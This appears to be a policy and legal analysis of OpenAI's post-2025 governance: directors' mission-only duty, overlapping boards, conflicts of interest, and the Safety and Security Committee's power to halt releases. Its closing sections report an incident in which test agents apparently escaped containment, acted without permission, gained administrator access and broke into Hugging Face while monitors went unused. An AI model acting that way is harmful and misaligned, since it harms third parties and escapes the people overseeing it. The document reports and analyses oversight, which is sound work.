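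Suppose delaying a model for three months would cost stockholders $5 billion but slightly reduce the risk of a serious accident. Under the ordinary duty, a director could weigh the loss against the lower risk and vote to release the model. Under the mission-only rule, the director must ignore the loss and decide which choice is better for humanity.

The rule applies to the company's directors and to members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Not For Private Gain asked in May 2025 for a duty that also bound the company's officers, but paragraph 8 does not mention them. The omission matters because employees make many safety decisions that may never reach a board.

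In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the models had crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Resuming the tests was clearly a safety decision, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was involved.

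Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. The incidents are evidence of poor safety practice, but they don't show that any director considered stockholders' financial interests. Carelessness could breach a director's duty of care without violating this rule.

### Three decisions

OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security", so the following classification is an inference from the wording of the memorandum.

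| Decision | Duty of the company's directors | Nonprofit's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new model | Mission only, on whether the model is safe enough | The SSC can stop the release |
| Signing a large computing contract | Balance of interests, except on security terms | Not required |
| Cutting prices to speed adoption | Balance of interests, unless the cut makes a dangerous capability easier to obtain | Not required |

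The mission-only rule applies most clearly to a model release, because the memorandum specifically mentions halting one. Once the directors are satisfied that a model is safe, however, they can consider profit when they set its price or launch date. Safety and commercial questions are hard to separate in practice. If a competitor will launch in May and the safety tests will finish in June, the directors will probably discuss both facts at the same meeting.

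A computing contract is mainly a commercial purchase, so the mission-only rule probably would not apply to its size, though it would apply to terms such as who can access the files that contain a trained model. The size can still affect later safety decisions. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft, which it has to pay for out of revenue or new investment. Directors who later considered delaying a model would have to ignore the stockholders' losses, but they could legitimately worry that a company unable to pay its bills could not pursue the mission.

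A price cut has more to do with the mission than with safety. It could benefit humanity by giving more people access to AI. It could also lead employers to replace workers faster than they can find other jobs, or push competitors to rush their own releases. Few people would call any of this a security issue, so the directors may weigh it against profit. They may do the same in most decisions about who gains from AGI, which OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep free of shareholders' interests.

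### Who decides what counts as safety?

Paragraph 8 extends the mission-only rule to "all actions and decisions" that members of the SSC take in that role. For other matters, much depends on documents that OpenAI has not released. These include the contract between the company and the nonprofit that gives the committee its approval right, and a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board that sets out the committee's authority. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain reported that the company had still not explained publicly how it interpreted "safety and security".

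The company's managers will usually be the first to classify a decision as a safety issue or not, because they choose what to send to the directors and the committee. The directors can disagree with that classification. They may not consider profit once something counts as a safety issue, but the memorandum does not address whether they may consider it when deciding what counts. The rule's purpose suggests they may not, since they could otherwise avoid the rule whenever following it became expensive.

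The classification matters for contracts with armed forces. Managers could treat OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon as a sale to a large customer or as a decision about how the military may use a powerful technology. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC reviewed the contract. Lobbying is another uncertain case. If the company opposed a law requiring it to test its models more thoroughly, the directors might treat as a matter of public policy and cost what the public would consider a safety issue. Not For Private Gain regretted in 2025 that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying.

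### What the nonprofit lost and kept

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the company | The nonprofit, through a manager it wholly owned | The company's own board | The company's own board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| Priority of the mission | Above profit in every decision | At best, one interest to balance | Above profit on safety and security, otherwise one interest to balance |
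| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right by default | No special right |
| Promise to stop competing and help a safer rival | Part of the Charter, which came before profit | Not mentioned | Part of the Charter, but not of the company's certificate |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Covers the nonprofit's management of the company | Would not cover the company | Covers the nonprofit's use of its powers and the terms of the agreements |

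The nonprofit's biggest loss in the recapitalization was the power to give the company orders. Its directors could previously cancel a contract, change a price or stop a research project because they thought it would benefit humanity. Now they must ask the company's board to do so, and can replace its members if it refuses. They kept more direct power over safety, because their committee can halt a release without the company's directors agreeing.

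The comparison makes the old arrangement look stronger than it was in practice. In November 2023 the directors had all the powers in the table's first column, but they could not make Altman's dismissal last. None of the new provisions would stop employees from threatening to leave. But some of the nonprofit's remaining powers are now harder to remove, because its memorandum with California ends only if both sides consent in writing.

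### Was it a good settlement?

The coalition Not for Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" over the December 2024 plan, mainly because the nonprofit kept its power over safety decisions. But it considered the outcome a loss compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and called it "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". In its September 2026 report, the coalition described the restructuring as a major loss for the public. The blogger thezvi was harsher and wrote that the nonprofit would keep only "some measure of control".

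Jennings described the talks as long and intensive, and said they had produced a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". There is a good case that she and Bonta won a strong settlement. OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would give up control, and its investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a new structure. Without suing, the two officials kept the nonprofit in control and obtained a rule that OpenAI's lawyers had not offered in May. Transformer reported that OpenAI called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

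The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), who worry about investors, also think the nonprofit's powers are substantial. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they write that OpenAI tried to curb its directors in 2025, but that its origins as a nonprofit regulated by two states made this difficult. They warn that the directors could still harm investors, who have no "kill switch" to dismiss the people guarding the mission. The shareholders' two-thirds vote can remove only the company's directors, and the nonprofit names their replacements. Fried and Reiter consider the lack of a kill switch a defect, but for someone who wants the directors to be able to resist investors, it is evidence that the attorneys general preserved some real power for the nonprofit.

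The settlement was strongest on the matters Jennings had chosen to press. The Delaware Department of Justice lists these as the priority of the safety mission, the nonprofit's control, and its fair treatment in money and access to technology. The nonprofit lost its exclusive right to govern AGI, which is not on that list. Not for Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but acknowledged that such a right would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

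### Would the powers survive a stock-market listing?

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a public offering. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) described the company as "technically under the control of a nonprofit". By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). The latest report, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), puts the listing in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped for more in September, but investors were less interested than it expected.

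Under California's memorandum, the nonprofit would by default keep its powers if the company went public, because they depend on its holding Class N stock. To remove them by amending its certificate, the company would need the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain knew of no amendments to the certificate as of September 2026.

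The nonprofit could therefore lose these powers only if its directors agreed or a court intervened. Its directors might come under pressure to agree, because investors in a public offering could demand a lower price for shares in a company whose directors they cannot choose. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of any negotiation over giving up the powers.

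The SSC's approval right could be easier to weaken, because it depends on the unpublished contract. OpenAI must send California any material amendment "promptly", which could mean after it takes effect, but must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would continue after a listing. Outsiders cannot check this in the confidential filing, but a public prospectus would have to describe the rights attached to each class of stock.

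A listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and the mission. While the company is private, they need 2% of the stock to sue, which would be worth $25 billion at the valuation OpenAI is now seeking. Under Delaware's PBC statute, shares worth $2 million are enough once a company is listed on a national exchange. An investor could then sue the directors for sacrificing too much profit or for neglecting the mission. If an investor complained about profit lost to a decision on safety or security, the directors could answer that the company's certificate had forbidden them to consider profit in that decision.

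## Directors who sit on both boards

The nonprofit can replace the company's directors, veto changes to its mission and halt its models. But nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the nonprofit's board would mostly be using these powers on its own members. In 2019, when OpenAI first took investors' money, it had a rule about which directors could vote when profit and the mission conflicted. No document published since the recapitalization repeats it.

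### The voting rule of 2019

OpenAI promised, when it announced the capped-profit partnership in March 2019, that only a minority of directors would have a financial stake. It also promised to exclude those directors from votes where investors' or employees' interests might conflict with the mission.

A minority of an eight-member board is at most three directors, and three directors worked for the company. Reid Hoffman's position was less clear because his charitable foundation had invested, and OpenAI did not explain whether that gave him a stake.

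After Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) described a stricter rule that nobody on the board could have a financial interest in OpenAI. That was probably a misunderstanding, since Sutskever later testified that he had equity.

The 2019 rule applied only to stakes in OpenAI, so a director who owned part of a supplier could still vote on that supplier's contract. The announcement also did not specify who would decide which votes involved a conflict.

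The rule probably did not survive in its old form because the partnership it referred to no longer exists. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent and the whole enterprise to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but it does not bar directors from owning the company's stock, or from voting if they do. The conflict-of-interest policies might contain a similar voting rule, but Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed their details.

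### The two boards in late 2026

| Director | Background | Role at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair | Runs Sierra, an AI startup | Director and chair |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
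| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Founder of an infrastructure investment firm | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Non-voting observer |

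All eleven sit on the nonprofit's board. Two bankers, Vélez and Vince, joined in July 2026, and Christiano joined later that year. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the bankers' appointment to a possible stock-market listing in 2027. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said their experience would be invaluable "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". The announcement also mentions their philanthropic work, but Taylor's reason has more to do with running a growing company than with supervising one.

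When the two bankers joined, OpenAI still had until late October to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It could have met that need by keeping one of the bankers off the company's board, but it appointed both to that board.

### Was Christiano a "current" director?

Paragraph 14 of California's memorandum required that, within a year, at least one current nonprofit director, in addition to the safety committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was appointed on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline.

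He fits the wording only if "current" means in office when the year ended, because he had not yet joined when the parties signed in October 2025. But on that reading the word adds nothing, since anyone serving on a board is a current member of it. OpenAI's description of its structure also suggests that "current" means in office at the signing. OpenAI says a second director "will also transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board", which sounds like an existing director giving up a seat at the company.

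According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary of its terms, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* described the commitment the same way when the agreements came out.

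OpenAI therefore satisfied Delaware's version but probably not the literal wording of California's. Even OpenAI's critics have made little of this. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile scorecard published a year after the agreements, accepts that Christiano's appointment "just barely" met the requirement. Not For Private Gain left out the word "current" when it paraphrased the paragraph. California's attorney general could also have accepted the substitution privately.

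If one of the nine dual directors had left the company's board instead, eight of the nonprofit's ten directors (80%) would have been dual directors, a slightly smaller share than the nine of eleven now (82%). An outsider may also bring more independence than a colleague who had helped run the company. A serving director would have found it awkward to write, as Christiano did in a social media post quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

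### One director and a three-month delay

Suppose managers plan to release a profitable model in March, and someone proposes delaying it until June. One of the directors who sit on both boards and must vote on the delay has no investments in the AI industry and wants only to do the job properly.

In the first version of the case, testers have found that the model could help criminals break into hospital networks, and engineers need three months to fix the problem. The mission-only rule bars the director from considering lost profit on the company's board, and the director's duty on the nonprofit's board is also to the mission. The director must judge whether waiting is better for humanity in both roles, so holding both seats creates no conflict of duties.

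In the second version the model is safe, but the company could use the three months to prepare a cheap edition for schools and clinics in poor countries and release both together. This is a commercial decision. Say, for illustration, that the delay is worth $1 billion to the public and costs stockholders $2 billion. The company's directors must balance the two, and the law does not tell them how. If *w* is the weight a director gives to the public benefit and 1 − *w* the weight given to stockholders, the director favors the delay when

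*w* × 1 > (1 − *w*) × 2

which requires *w* to be more than two thirds. A director who weighs the two equally votes to release in March and has done nothing wrong.

The same director then attends a meeting of the nonprofit's board, where stockholders' returns matter only to the extent that they serve the mission. The nonprofit owns about 22.5% of the stock, so the delay would cost it about $450 million that it could have spent on grants. Even after subtracting that amount, humanity gains $550 million from waiting. The nonprofit has no vote on the launch date, but it could ask the company's board to reconsider and replace directors who refuse. The director must decide whether a lawful vote on the company's board was bad enough for the mission to justify removal from that board.

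Directors can often avoid this contradiction. The statute would let them give the public benefit a weight of three quarters, and a director who did so would vote for the delay on the company's board as well. Directors who sit on both boards could therefore apply the mission to commercial decisions that the nonprofit cannot veto. They can also bring commercial habits to the nonprofit, and its stock makes that easier. If the delay cost stockholders more than about $4.4 billion, the nonprofit's share of the loss would exceed the $1 billion benefit, and a director who counted that share as lost grants would oppose the delay on both boards.

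In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court held that there is "no dilution" of a director's obligation to either company when one person serves on both boards. Two directors of a parent company who also sat on its subsidiary's board had used the subsidiary's information to study what the parent could afford to pay for the rest of the subsidiary's shares. They concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. They did not show the study to the subsidiary's other directors, and the minority stockholders got $21 a share.

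In *Weinberger*, the investors needed protection from a parent company. At OpenAI the parent is a charity, and the worry is mostly that dual directors will favor the subsidiary. The minority stockholders in *Weinberger* could sue because they had lost money, but the schools and clinics in the example would have no such claim.

### Losing a second opinion

A separate board might notice something that the company's board had missed. Suppose each board overlooks a serious problem in one decision out of five. Two boards with different members and independent sources of information would both overlook it only once in 25 decisions:

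0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If the same people sit on both boards and have the same information, the second vote adds nothing and the figure stays at one in five. Real boards would fall between this case and full independence, because even boards with different members would get much of their information from the same managers. Directors who sit on both boards also have a reason to defend the first decision, because they made it.

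Kolter and Christiano can offer a fresh view but do not have the votes to act on it alone. If the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes out of eleven to replace a company director, so at least four dual directors would have to join them. Those dual directors would be voting to remove a colleague from the company board who also serves with them on the nonprofit's board, and who had perhaps voted the same way they had.

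Not For Private Gain made a similar argument in its November 2025 statement. It wrote that if the dual directors were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss would be "effectively meaningless". It doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, went further and told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but there was no second board for directors to sit on at the time, and only one of the four who dismissed him is still a director.

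The nonprofit also has few people outside the board who could prepare an independent view. Inside Philanthropy reported that the nonprofit had begun looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by midyear. It had hired a chief financial officer and a director of operations. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff were assigned to help the nonprofit oversee the company.

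Taylor chairs both boards, and his testimony in the Musk trial suggests how he sees the division of work between the nonprofit and the company. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer was not a formal statement of the nonprofit's powers. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a charity whose most important power is to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

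### Would separate boards fragment control?

OpenAI justifies the shared seats partly as a way to "avoid fragmented governance", and the argument has some merit. A nonprofit board that met four times a year and knew the company only through managers' presentations would be easy to mislead, and the directors believed they had been misled before November 2023. Directors who also sit on the company's board have the right to question its managers and can see a problem early. Two boards that disagreed might also delay urgent decisions, and managers could take each request to whichever board was more likely to approve it.

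But directors don't need a vote on the company's board to get its information. Paragraph 10 of California's memorandum lets the safety committee's chair attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. Christiano is also an observer, though the memorandum does not guarantee observer rights to a second director. OpenAI could give the same access to five or six nonprofit directors who had no seat on the company's board, and leave a few directors on both to keep the boards in touch.

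The remaining argument for sharing directors is that two separate boards might disagree. When a business owns all of a subsidiary, disagreement is usually just a nuisance, because both exist to make profits for the same owners. OpenAI gave its nonprofit control over the company because investors' interests and humanity's might differ. When they do, the nonprofit's board is supposed to resist, even though this causes some delay.

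OpenAI's own advisers seem to have seen the problem with shared directors. Its Nonprofit Commission recommended a clearer separation between the charitable mission and commercial demands, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that the nonprofit and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

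Bell compared OpenAI with California's nonprofit health insurers, which became for-profit companies in the 1990s. Their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards. The comparison supports independent grantmaking, but those foundations didn't have to run an insurer. OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 would have similarly separated the nonprofit from the company, ending its control of the company.

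The Chronicle's critics also mention the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, and describe its board as fully independent. This is a closer comparison, but the two boards are not fully separate, because the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the drug company in November 2025.

### Directors' outside business interests

A director who sits on both boards can have conflicting duties even without a financial stake. Any director, including one who sits on only one board, can also have a personal conflict of interest, which arises when a decision affects the director's own wealth or business. Several of OpenAI's directors have both kinds of conflict.

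| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | More than $2 billion in roughly nine companies, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion | All do business with OpenAI. Helion has discussed selling it power |
| Altman and D'Angelo | Shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker | Cerebras has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI |
| Taylor | Runs Sierra | Sierra is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" |
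| Ogunlesi | Leads Global Infrastructure Partners, an investor in data centers and energy | His firm gains if AI companies need more of both |
| Vélez | Runs Nubank | Nubank is a customer |
| Vince | Runs BNY | BNY is a customer |

The details for Altman, D'Angelo and Taylor come from *OpenAI Report Card*, which draws on press reports and documents from the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain identified the two banks as customers important enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. The nonprofit's announcement of Vélez and Vince does not mention that their companies buy from OpenAI. Ogunlesi's interest is the least direct, because it doesn't depend on any particular deal with OpenAI.

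*OpenAI Report Card* calls these deals "a pattern of self-dealing", which is a stronger claim than the holdings alone can support. Owning shares gives a director a reason to seek a deal or better terms, but self-dealing would mean that the director had used the position to get them. OpenAI needs a great deal of power and computing, and Cerebras may have made the best offer. Still, the size of Altman's holdings explains why they have prompted official inquiries.

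These interests also differ from those of OpenAI's investors. Altman has no direct stake in the company, so he may gain more from what it spends with suppliers he partly owns than from what it earns. If OpenAI overpaid one of them, its investors and the nonprofit would both lose. A bank that buys OpenAI's models would prefer lower prices than investors would. But most of these interests, like those of investors, weigh against a delay, because suppliers sell more when OpenAI grows quickly and customers generally want better models sooner.

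### Who decides that a director is independent

OpenAI counts all of the nonprofit's eleven directors except Altman as independent, including eight of the nine on the company's board. Under California's memorandum, the company's independent directors cannot be employees or managers. They also cannot have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board", so the company's own board decides whether they meet this second condition.

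The memorandum requires a majority of the directors to be independent, which means at least five of the nine. Six have ties listed above, and one of those six is an employee. Even if the other three (Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman) are all independent, the company meets the requirement only if its board decides that at least two of the five non-employees with ties are independent too.

Treating these directors as independent may well be reasonable. Nubank has more than 135 million customers and probably doesn't depend on one software supplier, so its founder can risk annoying OpenAI. D'Angelo showed some independence from management when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Taylor's case is harder, because his startup sells AI and is a partner of OpenAI, whose board he chairs. But each director whose independence is in question also judges colleagues who may be in the same position,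 which gives them all a reason to be lenient.

Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with this requirement. It acknowledged that the company complies if independent directors only have to be people who are not employees or managers, but argued that a majority of directors on both boards had business ties that could affect their judgment. It asked OpenAI to name the directors it considers independent at the company and to publish the standard it uses. The memorandum also requires three committees of independent directors, one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that these committees existed.

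OpenAI has answered such criticism mostly in general terms. It wrote to California's attorney general in May 2025 that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". The letter predates the Cerebras contract and the appointments of 2026. OpenAI did not answer the Chronicle's questions in January 2026.

### Training and recusal

Paragraph 21 of the memorandum requires dual directors to attend annual training, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on the duties they owe to each board. Not For Private Gain presumes that this training takes place, since nobody would expect a public announcement of it. Training can help a director remember which duty applies at which meeting, but it does not add a second person's judgment. It is also strange for an employee of the company to teach the nonprofit's directors how to supervise the company.

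According to the paragraph, the training is meant to ensure that the directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That describes their duty to the nonprofit and, on safety matters, their duty to the company. On commercial matters the company's directors must also consider stockholders, so a trainer who took the sentence literally would teach them the wrong law. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers would be useful here, because a lawyer who advises both boards has the same divided loyalty as the directors.

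The usual remedy for a personal conflict is recusal, where the director leaves the discussion and does not vote. It would work for the Cerebras contract, because Altman and D'Angelo could stay out and seven other directors could decide. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict policy, so outsiders cannot check whether it requires recusal.

OpenAI has been more open about a conflict outside the company. Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it disclosed that he would recuse himself at the center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement of Vélez and Vince two months earlier contained no similar statement about their banks.

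Recusal cannot solve the problem of directors sitting on both boards. If every such director withdrew from a nonprofit decision about the company, two of the nonprofit's eleven directors would remain, normally too few to hold a valid meeting. The nonprofit's board could instead delegate such decisions in advance to a committee of directors who are not on the company's board, but that committee could currently have only two members, Kolter and Christiano.

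## The Safety and Security Committee and its record

Kolter and Christiano, the only nonprofit directors without a vote on the company's board, serve on the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even if investors want it released. When OpenAI created the committee in 2024, it could only give advice, and Altman was one of its members.

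### From giving advice to halting releases

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman would lead the committee. Five employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the nine original members, including Altman, worked for the company whose safety they were reviewing. The committee made recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Nakasone joined in June and Kolter, who studies how to test AI models for weaknesses, in August.

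After the review, Altman and the other employees left the committee. Under the changes in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Kolter became chair of an "independent Board oversight committee", with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Along with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI also reported that the committee had reviewed the safety tests of its o1 model. Altman was probably still a member during the o1 review, since the announcement describes it as already done and the independent committee as yet to be formed.

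Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum on the 2025 recapitalization keeps the committee at the nonprofit rather than moving it to the company with the business. It requires members to consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. The chair cannot be a director of the company but can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees.

Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The framework sets levels of dangerous capability, for example in cyberattacks or biology, and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. The committee can still stop a model that meets these requirements, perhaps because it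 suspects that the tests missed something or because the framework does not cover the danger.

The committee's right to approve the company's safety actions is harder to interpret. The memorandum provides for an "effective approval right, consistent with current practice", but the practice OpenAI had described since 2024 was a power to delay releases. An approval right would require the company to wait for the committee's decision before a release, while a power to delay would let it go ahead unless the committee objected in time. The contract that would settle the question is not public.

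### How a release reaches the committee

Before OpenAI sells a new model, its staff test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders then brief the committee, which can allow the release, ask for more data, require further safeguards or stop the release.

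The committee depends on other people's work at every stage before its own review.

| Stage | Who does the work | What the committee might not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Company staff | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| Comparing the results with the thresholds | The Safety Advisory Group | Doubts that the group left out of its conclusions |
| Deciding whether the release is "major" | Probably the company's leaders | That a smaller release is happening at all |
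| Briefing the committee | The company's leaders | Results that the leaders omit or play down |

The third row matters because OpenAI (2025), in a summary of its safety commitments, described the committee as overseeing "major model releases" but did not define "major".

The committee has some other sources of information. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams and receive reports on models after their release. Kolter also sees the papers sent to the company's directors, though managers prepare most of them. The nonprofit has the right to demand a model and engineers to examine it, but this helps only if the committee has a reason to ask.

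An illustrative calculation shows how much the committee's effectiveness depends on this information. Suppose staff notice 80% of serious dangers, the committee hears about half of those, and it acts on 90% of what it hears. It would then act on 36% of all serious dangers:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

The figure would rise only to 40% if the committee acted on everything it heard, but it would double to 72% if the committee instead heard about everything the staff noticed.

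### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

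His testimony is important because he gave it under oath and because a delay postpones revenue. But he did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. OpenAI was also a defendant in a case about whether it had abandoned its charitable mission, so it benefited from testimony that the nonprofit could restrain the company.

The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive. Waiting two weeks for more test results costs the company little compared with withholding its main product for a year. Outsiders do not know what the committee asked for, so they cannot tell whether it has ever seriously tested the company's willingness to obey.

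In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still did not include the committee's authority to stop a release. OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, before the recapitalization.

### Who does the committee's work?

The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the nonprofit has no publicly known staff to help them oversee the company. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations. When OpenAI formed the committee, it promised to consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Outside advisers can answer the committee's questions, but they cannot replace employees who follow the company's work every week and notice what managers have not mentioned.

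On the day Kolter testified that the committee had delayed the company's models, Taylor told the same court that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". This view of the nonprofit may explain why it hired staff to make grants before hiring anyone to check the company's safety work.

The committee's membership also limits its independence from the company. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still members, they hold three of its five seats, and all three are also among the company's nine voting directors. D'Angelo also runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. Their duty on safety matters is the same in both roles, but by the time they review a product's safety, they may have already approved its schedule or budget as company directors.

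Changes among OpenAI's safety staff could make the committee's work harder. The company's head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026. The following month, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may do the work just as well, but the committee has no staff of its own and must rely on OpenAI to find out who is now responsible for each risk.

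### The Hugging Face incident

The models that left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. They had been given exercises that measure hacking ability, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

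| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal server, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
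| 11–12 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert and connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

Some employees had seen warning signs six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July server crash did not know how important those signs were, so they treated the crash as a security fault to repair and let the tests resume. In the technical report, which Axios quotes, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI went further in its summary of the report the same day, writing that they "should have".

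OpenAI already used automated monitors to check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run them on these tests. It later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident and that the company was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. On 28 July, OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the committee and the company's Safety Advisory Group. In these statements, OpenAI did not mention anything the committee had asked for or decided. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the warning signs in May and June, or whether anyone consulted it before the tests resumed. By 10 September, Kolter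 had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

OpenAI disclosed more over the following weeks. A week after its first disclosure, it added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. The August report revealed that they had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. In the meantime, outsiders pressed for more detail, and Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The agents' behavior took time to reconstruct, so the delay does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything. Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also published their own assessment of the agents' behavior, which gave the review some independent scrutiny.

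The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It would never have reached the committee as a proposed product, so a power to halt releases could not have stopped it. The committee's formal authority is broader and covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", which would include internal tests. But both formal requests Kolter described were about delaying models. OpenAI now describes safety as starting well before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, begins with containing models during research, then covers internal use and public release.

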